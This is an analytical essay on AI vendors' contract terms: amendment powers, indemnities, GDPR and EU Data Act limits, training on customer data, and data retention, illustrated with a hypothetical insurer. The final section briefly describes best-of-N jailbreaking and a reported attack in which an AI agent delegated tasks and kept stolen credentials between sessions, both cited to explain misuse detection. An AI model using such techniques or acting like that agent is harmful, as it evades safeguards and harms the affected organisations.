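The cloud companies rank their contract documents differently. In the versions current in 2025, Amazon's AWS Customer Agreement ranked its service terms above the main agreement and its other policies below the main agreement. The Microsoft Customer Agreement put product-specific use rights above the general terms, and the data protection addendum above both. Google Cloud's agreement ranked the data processing addendum first, the main agreement second and the remaining web terms last. Google's ranking gave customers the most protection against a web page that contradicts the main agreement.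 Anthropic's terms also require customers that use Claude through Google or Amazon to comply with the host's policies.

### Rights not granted and warranties

Contracts often reserve every right they do not grant. In OpenAI's 2023 terms this mainly favoured OpenAI, since customers received only the rights to the services that it "explicitly granted". The 2025 agreement is reciprocal: customers get no intellectual property rights in the services beyond those stated, and OpenAI gets none in customer content. Anthropic's clause is also reciprocal and excludes rights "by implication or otherwise".

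These clauses assign residual rights much as Grossman and Hart would, with each party keeping any rights in its own asset that it has not signed away. The insurer cannot argue that relying on a model for three years gave it an implied licence to keep using it, nor can the vendor claim an implied right to reuse the insurer's claim files on the grounds that they passed through its servers.

Feedback is an exception. OpenAI may use a customer's feedback on its services "without restriction or compensation", and Anthropic may use it without obligation to the customer. If the insurer reports that the model misreads plumbers' invoices and attaches ten real invoices to the report, the report is feedback, but the invoices are probably still customer content. Neither agreement defines the boundary between the two.

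OpenAI warrants that its services will perform as its documentation describes, but it can revise that documentation, and the agreement doesn't specify which version counts. OpenAI fixes the date of its policies and its indemnity but defines documentation only as what it provides or publishes. If OpenAI removed a feature from the documentation and then from the service, the customer would have to argue that the older version still applied, and would need a saved copy to prove what OpenAI had promised.

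Anthropic gives no performance warranty in its standard terms. It warrants only that it has the authority to enter into the contract and will not breach its own corporate rules by doing so. It otherwise provides its services "as is". A customer that notices worse answers from an unchanged model therefore cannot cite a promised level of quality.

### An indemnity that OpenAI cannot freely reduce

OpenAI has limited its own freedom to change one important term, the indemnity, which is its promise to cover a customer's losses if a third party claims that the model's output infringes their intellectual property. The indemnity is in the *Service terms*, which OpenAI can normally revise. But the May 2025 agreement incorporates the indemnity as it stood when the contract began, exempts it from the cap on liability, and forbids OpenAI to reduce the protection materially "without Customer's written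 agreement". The April 2026 government version repeats these provisions.

The promise not to weaken the indemnity is in the main agreement, but the *Service terms* prevail over that agreement. Read literally, the precedence clause might therefore allow new service terms to override the promise with a weaker indemnity. An arbitrator would be unlikely to accept that reading, because it would make the promise pointless, and California law favours readings that give effect to every part of a contract.

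The exclusions are a more realistic weakness. The indemnity does not apply if the customer "disabled, ignored, or did not use any relevant citation, filtering or safety features". OpenAI decides which features to offer, so if it introduced a new filter for copied text and the insurer did not switch it on, the insurer could lose the indemnity without any change to its wording. OpenAI can also exclude new products from the start, as it has with Prompt-to-Voice, which creates synthetic voices from written descriptions.

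Even so, the clause is good evidence that a vendor can keep a document online, revise it for new customers and still protect existing ones. OpenAI would struggle to argue that similar protection for a usage policy or a retention rule is technically impossible. Keeping an old model available would cost the vendor more than keeping old indemnity wording, though, because the model needs computers to run on.

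### What contract law adds

Both companies choose California law for their standard contracts with customers outside Europe, and Irish law for those with customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Both laws limit the vendor's power to amend the contract, though less than a customer might hope.

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to give thirty days' notice of changes it considers material, and as much notice as reasonably possible of changes the law requires. Other changes take effect when OpenAI posts them, and continued use counts as acceptance. A customer that disagrees may stop using the service or terminate "under Section 11", which allows termination only if the other party materially breaches the contract, becomes insolvent or goes out of business. Unless the customer terminates for cause, any unpaid minimum commitment falls due immediately. An insurer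 that had committed to spend $200,000 through an automated order page could reject the new terms and still owe the full balance.

Courts applying California law have set some limits on amendments. In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone company could not bind a customer to new terms merely by posting them, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website. In *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998), a California appeals court held that a bank could not use its reserved right to change account terms to add an arbitration clause, because the original agreements had not dealt with how to resolve disputes. By the same reasoning, a vendor might be unable to use an amendment alone to cover a subject the original contract did not address. However, both cases involved individuals, and a business that has agreed to notice by posting, as Anthropic's customers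 do, has a weaker argument against new terms.

California law also implies a duty of good faith in every contract. The duty matters most when one party has a discretionary power that affects the other, but it rarely overrides an express clause. In *Carma Developers v. Marathon* (1992), a lease let the landlord end it if the tenant asked to sublet. Rents had risen, and the landlord used the clause to take the gain for itself, which economists might well call hold-up. The California Supreme Court sided with the landlord because the lease expressly allowed this.

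A California appeals court took a similar view in *Third Story Music v. Waits* (1995), where a record company had the express right not to market Tom Waits's recordings. The court would restrict such a right only if the contract would otherwise contain no real promise. A vendor that changes a filter for all customers for a plausible safety reason is therefore unlikely to breach its duty of good faith. A vendor that applied a new restriction to one customer to extract a higher price would be easier to challenge, unless the contract clearly allowed this. Irish law offers customers less help because it has no general duty of good faith in contracts, as the Irish Court of Appeal held in *Flynn v Breccia* (2017).

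Confidentiality terms protect customers better when the contract is silent. Both vendors treat customer content as confidential and may use it only to exercise their rights and meet their obligations under the contract. If the contract gives no right to use the content for a new purpose, the vendor must add one first or it will be in breach.

Confidentiality protection can be weaker after a contract ends. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement does not list confidentiality among the clauses that survive termination, though its government version and Anthropic's standard terms do. Trade secret law can still cover some of an OpenAI customer's information, if the information has commercial value because it is secret and the customer has taken reasonable steps to protect it. An insurer's fraud-scoring rules might qualify, but a routine letter to a policyholder probably wouldn't.

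Compensation may also be small. OpenAI and Anthropic generally limit their liability to the fees paid in the previous twelve months. Suppose the insurer pays $60,000 a year, and a careless disclosure of its pricing rules costs it $2 million in profits. OpenAI's agreement allows claims for lost profits after a breach of confidentiality, but only up to $60,000 unless OpenAI was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. Anthropic's standard terms exclude lost profits even for such a breach. Both companies send most disputes to a single arbitrator, so there will probably be few public rulings on what these clauses mean.

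### Rules that bind despite the contract

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits what the parties can agree about personal data. It defines a controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. When a European insurer sends a claim file to an AI vendor, the insurer is normally the controller and the vendor the processor. Under Article 28, the processor may act only on the controller's documented instructions, unless EU or national law requires otherwise. If the processor itself decides why and how to use the data, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that use.

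A company that uses personal data for its own purposes is a controller even if the contract calls it a processor, as the law firm Bird & Bird explains in *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on controllers and processors*. It then needs its own legal basis and has its own duties to the people whose data it uses. So if the contract is silent, the vendor may not use personal data for its own purposes.

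However, the vendor often drafts the instructions. In its data processing addendum, effective 1 January 2026, OpenAI (2025) defines the customer's documented instructions as the addendum itself, the main agreement, the order form and the customer's chosen settings. The May 2025 version of the main agreement allows OpenAI to use content to prevent abuse, a purpose that its 2023 terms did not list. Under these terms, the insurer has instructed OpenAI to look for abuse, but a regulator could still ask whether OpenAI was acting for the insurer or for itself.

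Changes to the instructions raise a similar problem. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, addressed it in draft guidelines in 2020. According to the law firm Elvinger Hoss in *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, the draft required processors to notify the controller of any change to a processing agreement and obtain its approval, and publishing the change on a website was not enough. EFDPO, a federation of data protection officers' associations, objected that this contradicted the law in some jurisdictions. The final *Guidelines 07/2020 on the concepts of controller and processor in the GDPR* (2021) kept the requirement but let processors decide on non-essential technical means.

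The guidelines are the regulators' interpretation and do not have the force of legislation. If they are right, a vendor cannot change how it handles a European customer's personal data just by posting a notice on its website, even if the contract allows updates that way. The draft also made clear that a customer that accepts a vendor's standard terms takes full responsibility for complying with the GDPR, so the insurer may be responsible for a clause it could not negotiate.

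The law visibly affects the right to object. If OpenAI adds a subcontractor to handle personal data, the customer has thirty days to object. If the parties cannot resolve the objection, either may terminate the affected services, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees for the remaining period. The update clause in the May 2025 agreement includes no such refund for a customer that rejects a change to the general terms.

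The EU Data Act extends some protection to non-personal business data. *Unfair contractual terms related to data access and use between enterprises*, from the law firm Hannes Snellman, reproduces Article 13, under which an unfair term that one business unilaterally imposes on another does not bind the second business. The rule covers terms on data access and use, and on liability and remedies for breaching data-related obligations. It applies to contracts concluded after 12 September 2025, and under the Act's transitional rules it will reach older contracts of indefinite length from September 2027. The parties cannot agree to exclude it.

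A customer that just clicks "I agree" may get no protection. According to the recitals that Hannes Snellman reproduces, a term is unilaterally imposed only if the other business tried to negotiate it and could not influence it. The insurer should therefore object in writing before accepting, even if it expects a refusal. The vendor then has to prove that it did not impose the term.

Mondaq's *Data Act Deep Dive Part 4 B2B Unfair Contractual Terms* describes the Act's two lists of unfair terms. Terms on the "black" list are always unfair, and those on the "grey" list are presumed to be. The black list includes limits on liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence. OpenAI's liability cap already makes an exception for both, while Anthropic's has no such exception but applies only as far as the law allows. The grey list includes terms that let one business use the other party's data in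 ways that significantly harm that party's legitimate interests, especially where trade secrets are involved.

Article 13 covers only data-related terms. It would be an obvious basis for challenging a clause that let a vendor mine the insurer's pricing rules, but not one that let the vendor replace the model. It is also unsettled whether sending a prompt to an AI model counts as "making data available", the activity the recitals refer to.

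The EU is considering amendments to both laws. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026) and must now negotiate with the European Parliament and the Commission. Rudl expected Parliament to settle its position in February 2027 (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 13 therefore remained unchanged in December 2026. One proposal would expressly permit proportionate early termination penalties, which would affect the cost of switching vendors (the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act*).

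The proposed change to the GDPR could matter more to AI vendors. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Daten-Omnibus* that the Council wants to state expressly that companies may rely on legitimate interest, rather than consent, to process personal data for developing and operating AI. The Council would keep the existing definition of personal data, as White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The new provision would give a controller a clearer legal basis, but it would not by itself allow a processor to ignore the customer's instructions or release a vendor from a contractual ban on training.

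### Does silence favour whoever runs the servers?

When the contract is silent, the vendor largely controls what happens in practice because it runs the computers, but what it is allowed to do depends on the kind of data or behaviour involved. A single insurance claim file can involve several kinds. The policyholder's name and address are personal data, and the insurer's instruction to flag plumbing bills above a certain amount is business information. The time of the request is usage data, and the model's reading of the bill is model behaviour.

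| Subject | Can the vendor act without the customer? | May it act if the contract is silent? | Is the customer likely to find out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal data under the GDPR | Yes, if it has access to the content | No, unless the law requires it | Possibly, through an audit or a breach notice |
| Other confidential content | Yes, if it has access to the content | Generally no | Unlikely without a leak |
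| Usage data | Yes | Probably, unless the data are personal or confidential | Unlikely |
| Model behaviour | Yes | Usually, within any warranty and the duty of good faith | Often, if it tests regularly |

The hypothesis holds best for model behaviour, because the customer has no general right to a particular answer. The reservation-of-rights clause leaves everything else about the service with the vendor. For content, the legal position is nearly the reverse, because both confidentiality and the GDPR require the vendor to have permission.

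Enforcing that position is harder, because a customer could have a strong legal claim and never learn of it. OpenAI's data processing addendum allows one audit a year at the customer's expense, if data protection law requires it, but OpenAI may provide a summary of its own audit reports instead where the law permits. These audit rights cover personal data. For the insurer's fraud thresholds, the May 2025 agreement provides only a yearly copy of an independent auditor's security report.

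Cloud marketplaces are a useful test because the company that built the model does not run the servers. Anthropic's terms give it an express right to review content sent to Covered Models on Amazon Bedrock and require customers to confirm the arrangement to the host. Anthropic would not have needed this clause if it could already review the content under a contract that was silent on the matter. The clause also supports a narrower version of the hypothesis, since a vendor without access to the servers needs the host's cooperation as well as the customer's permission.

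## Training on customer data

A vendor trains on customer data when it uses customer content to improve the model that processed it or another model. Deleting a claim file does not remove what a model has already learned from it, and the vendor can sell the improved model to the insurer's competitors. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon all promise not to train by default on business content sent to their main model services. Their promises differ in wording, and several kinds of data are borderline cases.

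### The right to train

The right to train is the right to use content to adjust a model's weights. A vendor does not need this right to deliver the service. For example, when a home insurer's claims tool sends the model a file about a burst pipe, the model computes an answer without changing its weights.

Owning content does not give a customer an unlimited right to train on it. The insurer owns the summaries that the model writes, but OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models. Anthropic may retain and review what customers send to its Covered Models, but it still may not train on that content, because that clause overrides only earlier promises about retention.

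The wording of the clause also affects which uses it forbids. OpenAI's May 2025 agreement bars the company from using customer content to "develop or improve the Services", whereas Anthropic, under its commercial terms, "may not train models" on that content. Suppose a vendor wanted to run an insurer's old claim files through an unreleased model to see how often it misread invoices. OpenAI's clause forbids this because the test would help improve the service. Anthropic's training clause does not, because the test involves no training, so the insurer would have to rely on the confidentiality clause instead.

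### What the five vendors promise

OpenAI may not train on customer content "unless Customer explicitly agrees to such use". ConductAtlas' *No Use of Customer Content for Training* shows the same wording in July 2026 and notes that the clause does not specify how a customer gives this agreement. It might be a signed letter or a box that an administrator ticks. The stricter version for US government customers also forbids OpenAI to use the content to train "any models" or "otherwise for commercial advantage" without explicit agreement.

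Anthropic's ban on training on customer data is in terms dated 17 June 2025, which were still current on 21 October 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*. The main way for customers to opt out of this protection is to join the Development Partner Program. The contract lets Anthropic train on whatever an enrolled customer submits, but Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* limits the program to Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's own API and excludes customers with zero data retention (ZDR). An administrator enrols the whole organisation, and Anthropic informs the members. The organisation can leave at any time, but Anthropic keeps the data it has already received for up to two years.

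The contract grants a broad permission, and the narrow limits on it appear on a help page. If Anthropic extended the program to other products, an enrolled customer would therefore have trouble arguing that it had agreed to share only Claude Code sessions.

Under the cloud terms in force in 2025, Google could not train or fine-tune AI models on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction. In its documentation for OpenAI models on Azure, Microsoft made a similar promise about foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which vendors build their products.

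Amazon's default depends on the service. In 2025, its Bedrock documentation ruled out using prompts to train Amazon's own models. For a list of older AI services, Amazon may use the content they process to improve them unless the customer opts out, according to a clause that ConductAtlas reproduces from terms dated 13 October 2026. *AI services opt-out policies*, part of AWS's documentation for its Chinese regions, gives model training as an example of such improvement. AWS says a small number of its services transfer customer data for this purpose.

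The list in 2025 included Textract, which reads text from scanned documents. An insurer might well use Textract to read a plumber's invoice before sending the text to Claude on Bedrock. Amazon would then apply opposite defaults for training to the same invoice.

| Vendor | Default for business content | How the customer changes the default | Exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (May 2025 wording, still in use in July 2026) | No use to develop or improve the services | Explicit agreement, in no specified form | May use content to enforce its policies and prevent abuse |
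| Anthropic (June 2025 terms) | No training of models | Development Partner Program | Feedback; fine-tuning for the customer's own use |
| Google Cloud (2025) | No training or fine-tuning of AI models | Permission or instruction | Feedback |
| Microsoft Azure (2025) | No training of foundation models | Permission or instruction | Processing to detect abuse |
| Amazon (Bedrock, 2025; other listed AI services, October 2026) | Bedrock: no training of Amazon's models. Listed services: use for improvement allowed | Listed services: the customer opts out | Listed services: content without personal data may improve other Amazon technology |

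These bans are specific rights, but most of them are in standard terms that the vendor can amend. Anthropic could drop its ban with thirty days' notice. Its terms provide that changes "will not apply retroactively", so the insurer would have a good argument that files it sent before the change stay protected. The insurer could also leave at once. Leaving would be expensive for a customer that had spent heavily on its integration, so unless the parties have signed a separate promise, the strength of the ban depends on how good the customer's alternatives are.

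### Where a ban may not reach

Feedback is the largest exception to Anthropic's ban on training on customer data. When an employee clicks thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the entire conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to *Is my data used for model training?*. The company first separates the conversation from user and customer IDs, but this does not remove a policyholder's name or a pricing rule from the text. Files from connectors such as Google Drive are not included unless someone has copied their content into the chat.

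Anthropic's contract does not clearly allow it to train on conversations that users rate. Anthropic may use the rating itself as feedback, but the conversation is customer content, and the ban on training has no exception for rated conversations. Anthropic could reply that the user chose to send the conversation as part of the feedback. Under OpenAI's agreement, it is similarly unclear whether a claims handler's click counts as the insurer's explicit agreement. Owners of Claude's Team and Enterprise plans can avoid the problem by disabling the rating buttons.

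Similar-looking requests for feedback can also lead to different treatment of customer data. In Claude Code, the `/feedback` command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. A separate survey asks whether Anthropic may look at the session transcript. If the user agrees, Anthropic keeps the transcript for up to six months and cannot train on it, according to its *Data usage* page. Few employees will know the difference, so control over a customer's data may in practice rest with any employee who responds to a bad answer.

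The bans cover customer content, so most usage metadata falls outside them. Claude Code, for example, logs response times, reliability and patterns of use but no code or file paths, and customers can switch this logging off. Cloud hosts also receive metadata. On 16 June 2026 Amazon changed its terms to let it notify Anthropic of metadata in requests to Anthropic's models, according to the machine-written summary in ConductAtlas' *AWS Service Terms* (2026). If the insurer labelled each request with a claim number, Amazon might treat that label as metadata. It would probably still be a submission under Anthropic's own terms, and therefore customer content.

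Amazon's July 2026 terms went further for AWS Config, a service that records how a customer has set up its cloud systems. According to ConductAtlas (2026), the new terms allow Amazon to use these records to improve Config and related security services unless the customer opts out. The terms of Western Cloud Data, which operates one of Amazon's Chinese regions, allow it to use information about usage to improve its services but forbid it to use account-level usage data to compete with the customer.

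A vendor de-identifies data by removing names and other identifying details, and aggregates data by combining records from many people or customers. Some software companies treat either step as enough to permit training. IPsoft's *Generative AI* (2024), for instance, allows the provider to train on inputs and outputs once it has de-identified and aggregated them. This protects the policyholder better than it protects the insurer. An insurer's rule such as "send any plumbing bill above $1,400 to an investigator" identifies nobody, so a model could still learn it from de-identified files.

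Anthropic's ban has no exception for de-identified content. OpenAI's data processing addendum mentions de-identified data only where the customer "permits or instructs" OpenAI to process personal data in that form under US privacy laws. It sets conditions for the practice and gives OpenAI no general permission. Amazon's terms for its listed AI services, in the mid-2026 version archived by ConductAtlas, let Amazon use content "that is not personal data" to improve its own and its affiliates' AI technologies. The insurer's trade secrets would usually not be personal data, so this limit would not protect them.

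The rules for safety classifiers are less clear. Vendors can improve these classifiers by training them on requests that earlier versions flagged as risky. OpenAI's agreement permits it to use content to "prevent abuse", but the next sentence forbids it to use content to improve the services. Training a better classifier does both, and the agreement does not settle which sentence prevails. The government version bans training "any models", which makes such training harder for OpenAI to justify under that version.

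Under Anthropic's commercial terms the answer appears clearer, because the terms forbid training models and a classifier is a model. However, the Claude Code documentation refers to a ban on training *generative* models, which would not cover a classifier that only sorts requests into safe and unsafe. The commercial terms should prevail over a documentation page, and Anthropic's consumer terms also support reading the ban to include classifiers. As ConductAtlas' *Model Training Opt-Out with Feedback and Safety Exceptions* describes, the consumer terms expressly allow training on conversations flagged for safety even after the user has opted out. Anthropic therefore knew how to write such an exception and left it out of the commercial terms.

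With fine-tuning, the customer asks for training, so the ban needs an exception. Anthropic allows fine-tuning "solely for Customer's use of the Fine-Tuning Services" and treats the training files as customer content. Its service terms do not specify who owns the resulting model. Google's terms did, according to *Googleの利用規約(AI/MLサービス)*, a Japanese page that reproduced them in 2024. Google owned the fine-tuned model, but only the customer could use it, and Google and others were still barred from using it after the contract ended. The customer therefore had an important part of control, the right to exclude others, without owning the model. It still depended on Google to run the model unless the service let it export a copy.

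Custom chatbots create a similar problem in ChatGPT. An employee might upload the insurer's claims manual to a "GPT", a customised version of ChatGPT, and share it with colleagues. Under the *Service terms* of November 2026, anyone who shares a GPT gives OpenAI an irrevocable licence to "use, test, store, copy" and distribute its contents. If these terms conflict with the main agreement, they prevail. The licence does not mention training, so the better reading is that there is no conflict and the main agreement's ban on training still applies. An insurer with a valuable manual might not want to rely on that reading, because it could be wrong.

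The largest gap in the insurer's protection arises when it uses the model through another company's software. Suppose the insurer buys claims software that runs on Claude. The software company is Anthropic's customer, and the insurer's employees are the software company's users. Anthropic's ban covers what those users submit, but Anthropic makes that promise to the software company, which can waive it. Only the software company's contract with the insurer, together with confidentiality and data protection law, limits what the software company does with its own copy of the claim files.

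### AI contracts and ordinary software contracts

Terms in the wider market seem to protect customers less than those of the large vendors. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* reports a comparison by Stanford Law School's CodeX centre, based on data from TermScout, a company that rates contracts. In 92% of AI contracts, the vendor claimed rights to use data beyond what the service required, compared with a market average of 63%. Only 33% of AI vendors protected customers against third parties' intellectual property claims (market average 58%), and 17% clearly committed to follow all applicable laws (36% for ordinary software).

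PYMNTS gives no sample size and does not explain how TermScout chose or classified the contracts, so the size of the gaps deserves little weight. The 92% may also include contracts that don't allow training, since a right to use data beyond delivering the service could equally be a right to compile usage statistics or look for abuse. OpenAI's standard agreement, for example, might count towards the 92% because of its abuse-prevention clause, even though it bans using content to improve services.

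Two-thirds of the AI vendors in the comparison did not indemnify customers against intellectual property claims, while OpenAI and Anthropic both do. Many of the vendors were therefore probably smaller companies, including some that add AI features to existing software.

Such companies have several reasons to ask for more. Many of their contracts predate generative AI and let the vendor use data to "improve" or "enhance" its products, wording that PYMNTS warns can extend to training. Their products are also specialised, so customer data can be more useful to them. A thousand water-damage claims add little to a general model trained on much of the internet, but they could noticeably improve a program that only assesses water damage. Large model vendors also have another source of conversations. Anthropic, for example, trains on those from consumer accounts whose owners have left the setting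 on.

Bargaining positions may differ too. An insurer that calls a model through an API can test a rival's model fairly easily. But replacing claims software that holds ten years of its records could take a year, so the software's supplier can press harder for data rights. Nobody appears to have measured how much each of these causes contributes.

### Should the user or the firm control the data?

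In *The Ownership of Data*, Dosis and Sand-Zantman (2020) ask whether the firm or the user should have the right to exploit data that a service generates. They follow Grossman and Hart in treating this as a residual control right. In their model, a single firm sells a service to many users. Each unit of use creates a unit of data that the firm or the user can sell later, but selling it reduces the user's privacy. Raw data have only part of their potential value, and the firm must pay to process them to get the rest.

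Who holds the right to the data matters only if the parties cannot write a complete contract about collecting, processing and selling it. Dosis and Sand-Zantman assume that they cannot, because a court may be able to check whether a firm used personal information at all, but not exactly what it extracted or how well it processed it. If the firm holds the right, it exploits all the data, including data whose use harms the user more than it benefits the firm. Users expect this, so those who value the service most use it less than they otherwise would. If users hold the right, they sell their data selectively, but the firm has no reason to process data that it does not control, so much of the value is lost.

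The better choice depends on the value of the data. As a simplified example, suppose the insurer's use of a model creates ten batches of claim files, and exploiting *n* batches costs the insurer *n*²/2 thousand dollars in lost secrecy. Processing a batch costs $1,000 and doubles its value.

If a processed batch is worth $6,000, a vendor with the right exploits all ten. It gains $50,000 after processing costs and the insurer loses $50,000, so their combined gain is zero. An insurer with the right releases three raw batches, gaining $9,000 at a cost of $4,500. Customer control is therefore better by $4,500, although neither arrangement matches the ideal of five processed batches, which would yield $12,500.

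If a processed batch is worth $16,000, vendor control yields $150,000 less the same $50,000 of harm, a joint gain of $100,000. If the insurer had control, it would release eight raw batches, for a joint gain of $32,000. With these numbers, vendor control produces the larger joint gain once a batch is worth more than about $6,500. The example holds the insurer's usage fixed, but in the full model usage and prices also adjust. In that model, both sides prefer users to have the right when data are worth little and the firm to have it when data are worth a lot, because the firm then compensates users through lower fees.

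Several of the assumptions fit business customers poorly. The firm in the model is a monopolist, whereas the insurer can choose between at least five vendors. The users in the model are consumers who cannot process their own data, whereas a large insurer can, for instance by fine-tuning a model for itself, so less value is lost when it keeps the right. The parties can also evidently write a flat ban on training into a contract. The model's difficulty returns only when they try to permit some training and limit its extent, which may help explain why vendors offer bans with an opt-in rather than finely graded permissions.

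Dosis and Sand-Zantman also model the harm as a loss of privacy that grows with each unit of data. With trade secrets, the first disclosure may cause most of the harm, since a competitor needs to learn a fraud threshold only once. They acknowledge that such costs might not rise steadily, but expect their main trade-off to hold even then.

Data can also serve many users at once. The insurer still has its files after a vendor trains on them, which is an argument for wider use. Dosis and Sand-Zantman cite a growth model by Jones and Tonetti that centres on this feature and finds gains when consumers control their data. Neither model deals directly with a business that loses its advantage when competitors learn what it knows. In that case, competitors would gain part of what the insurer loses, so society might lose less than the insurer does, leaving aside the insurer's weaker incentive to develop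 good rules.

In one extension of the model, the firm offers two products, one that lets it exploit the data and one that does not. Users with modest needs choose the first, while heavy users choose the second. Profits and users' welfare are both higher than when the firm has the data rights and offers no such choice. Consumer and business plans for AI models divide customers in roughly the same way. In 2025, OpenAI offered some API customers free daily usage in return for sharing their inputs and outputs.

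### Uses that nobody foresaw

A contract signed before generative AI may permit some uses of data without mentioning training. Control over training then depends on how the contract describes the permitted uses. OpenAI's agreement lists the purposes for which OpenAI may use content and excludes everything else, so the customer keeps control over unforeseen uses. A clause that lets a vendor use data "to improve its products" gives that control to the vendor, because the vendor can argue that each new technique is an improvement.

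American courts have met the same problem in copyright licences. In *Cohen v. Paramount Pictures* (1988), a federal appeals court held that a 1969 licence to show a film on television did not let the studio sell videocassettes containing the licensor's song. The licence had reserved all rights that it did not grant. In *Boosey & Hawkes v. Disney* (1998), another appeals court read a 1939 licence to use Stravinsky's *The Rite of Spring* in a motion picture more broadly, to cover home video. An insurer with an old software contract would cite *Cohen*, particularly if the contract reserved rights, and its supplier would cite *Boosey & Hawkes*.

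*Fastcase v. Alexi* concerns whether a data licence allowed the licensee to use the data for a generative AI product. Fastcase, a legal research company, licensed its collection of court decisions to Alexi in 2021. At that time, lawyers at Alexi prepared research memos with the help of software. Alexi later sold a generative AI product for legal research. Fastcase sued in a federal court in Washington, DC, in November 2025, alleging that the licence allowed only internal research and that Alexi had used the data to train and run a competing commercial service. Alexi disputes the claims. At the start of 2026, the case was at an early stage and the court had not ruled on what the licence allowed.

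Unlike in an AI service contract, the AI company here was the one paying for access to data, but the gap in the contract is much the same. "Internal research" could describe the work of Alexi's lawyers in 2021, and Alexi might argue that it also describes training a model in-house. If Fastcase is right, the licence had already settled the question and Alexi breached it. A ruling would be most useful to other companies if the court explained whether training is a separate use or a step towards the product a company sells.

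### Accusations against software vendors

Customers have more often obtained changes through public protest than through court judgments. In August 2023, users noticed that Zoom's terms appeared to allow the video-meeting company to train AI on their calls. Zoom first promised not to do so without consent, and within days promised not to train AI on audio, video or chat content at all. Slack, a workplace messaging service, faced similar complaints in May 2024 because it used customer data for some machine-learning features unless customers emailed the company to opt out. Slack rewrote its explanation and stated that it did not train large language models on customer data, but it kept the opt-out system.

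Adobe's customers feared that updated terms gave the company broad rights over their work. PYMNTS reports that Adobe clarified its policies and committed not to train AI on customer data, while continuing to train its image generator, Firefly, on a licensed collection. Zoom and Adobe had apparently claimed broader rights in their terms than they were prepared to defend in public. Such reversals happen when somebody reads the terms and many customers care, which is less likely with a small supplier of claims software.

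The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, warned in February 2024 that a company may be acting unfairly or deceptively if it quietly changes its privacy commitments to allow AI training on data it has already collected. The warning gives customers some protection that their contracts may not, but no right to compensation.

Figma, which makes design software, faces a more direct challenge in a proposed class action filed in a California federal court in November 2025. The plaintiffs allege that Figma trained generative AI tools on customers' designs without permission, after automatically opting customers in without telling them. Figma denies using customer data for training without explicit authorisation. PYMNTS reports no decision. If the allegations are true, the court may have to decide whether a setting the vendor switched on counts as the customer's permission.

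## Storing and inspecting customer data

A vendor that keeps its promise not to train on customer content may still store that content and let people read it. Control over storage is the right to decide whether a record is kept after the model answers, where it is kept and for how long. Control over inspection is the right to decide which people and programs may read the record, and for what purpose.

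In 2026 Anthropic changed its rules on storing and inspecting customer data but kept its ban on training. From June it required a stored record of everything that business customers sent to its newest models, and approved reviewers could read what its software flagged. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, published on 1 September, states that the company has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission "and never will". A home insurer could accept that assurance and still not want a reviewer to read a policyholder's account of a burglary.

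Even before June, zero data retention (ZDR) had exceptions. Under its arrangements with some API customers, Anthropic did not store their content "except where needed to comply with law or combat misuse", but it still kept the results of its safety classifiers. The arrangements did not cover Claude for Work or beta products unless the parties agreed otherwise. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) explains in a footnote that the company keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material, even for ZDR customers, because US law requires it to report them.

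### The rule of 9 June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to all customers and Claude Mythos 5, which shares the same underlying model but has fewer safeguards, to approved partners only. It designated both as Covered Models, its label for models whose capabilities it thinks call for extra safeguards. Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and answers to be kept for at least 30 days on every platform. Flagged content can be kept for up to two years, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

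Customers with ZDR kept it by default. If a workspace (a subdivision of a customer's account) has ZDR, its requests to a Covered Model return an error, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models under a Business Associate Agreement (BAA)*. An administrator must turn on retention for that workspace before it can use the model, and the customer's other workspaces keep ZDR. The insurer could therefore use Fable 5 in one workspace to test software on invented claims, and an older model in another to process real claims.

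Anthropic says it needs the rule because some misuse shows up only across many requests. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work. A filter that checks each request separately and then discards it cannot detect the pattern. Stolen credentials are hard to detect for the same reason, because a thief using the insurer's API key looks like the insurer until somebody compares the traffic with the insurer's usual requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, cites from Anthropic's September threat report an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent delegated tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

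These examples are a good argument for keeping some record for some time. OpenAI accepted the same diagnosis in August, even though it was advertising its privacy protections and had a commercial reason to deny it. But the examples don't show that the record should be kept for 30 days or that the vendor has to hold it.

According to Anthropic, none of its employees can read the stored conversations by default. The company says that when automated systems flag something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic decides what its software flags, and neither it nor OpenAI had disclosed its specific criteria when DeepLearning.AI compared them.

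The change was larger on Amazon Bedrock. Customers' data had stayed inside Amazon's systems with every earlier Claude model there, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). To use Fable 5, customers had to choose the `provider_data_share` setting, and AWS warned that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Securosis, a security research firm, complained that Amazon had gone from neutral broker to "passthrough".

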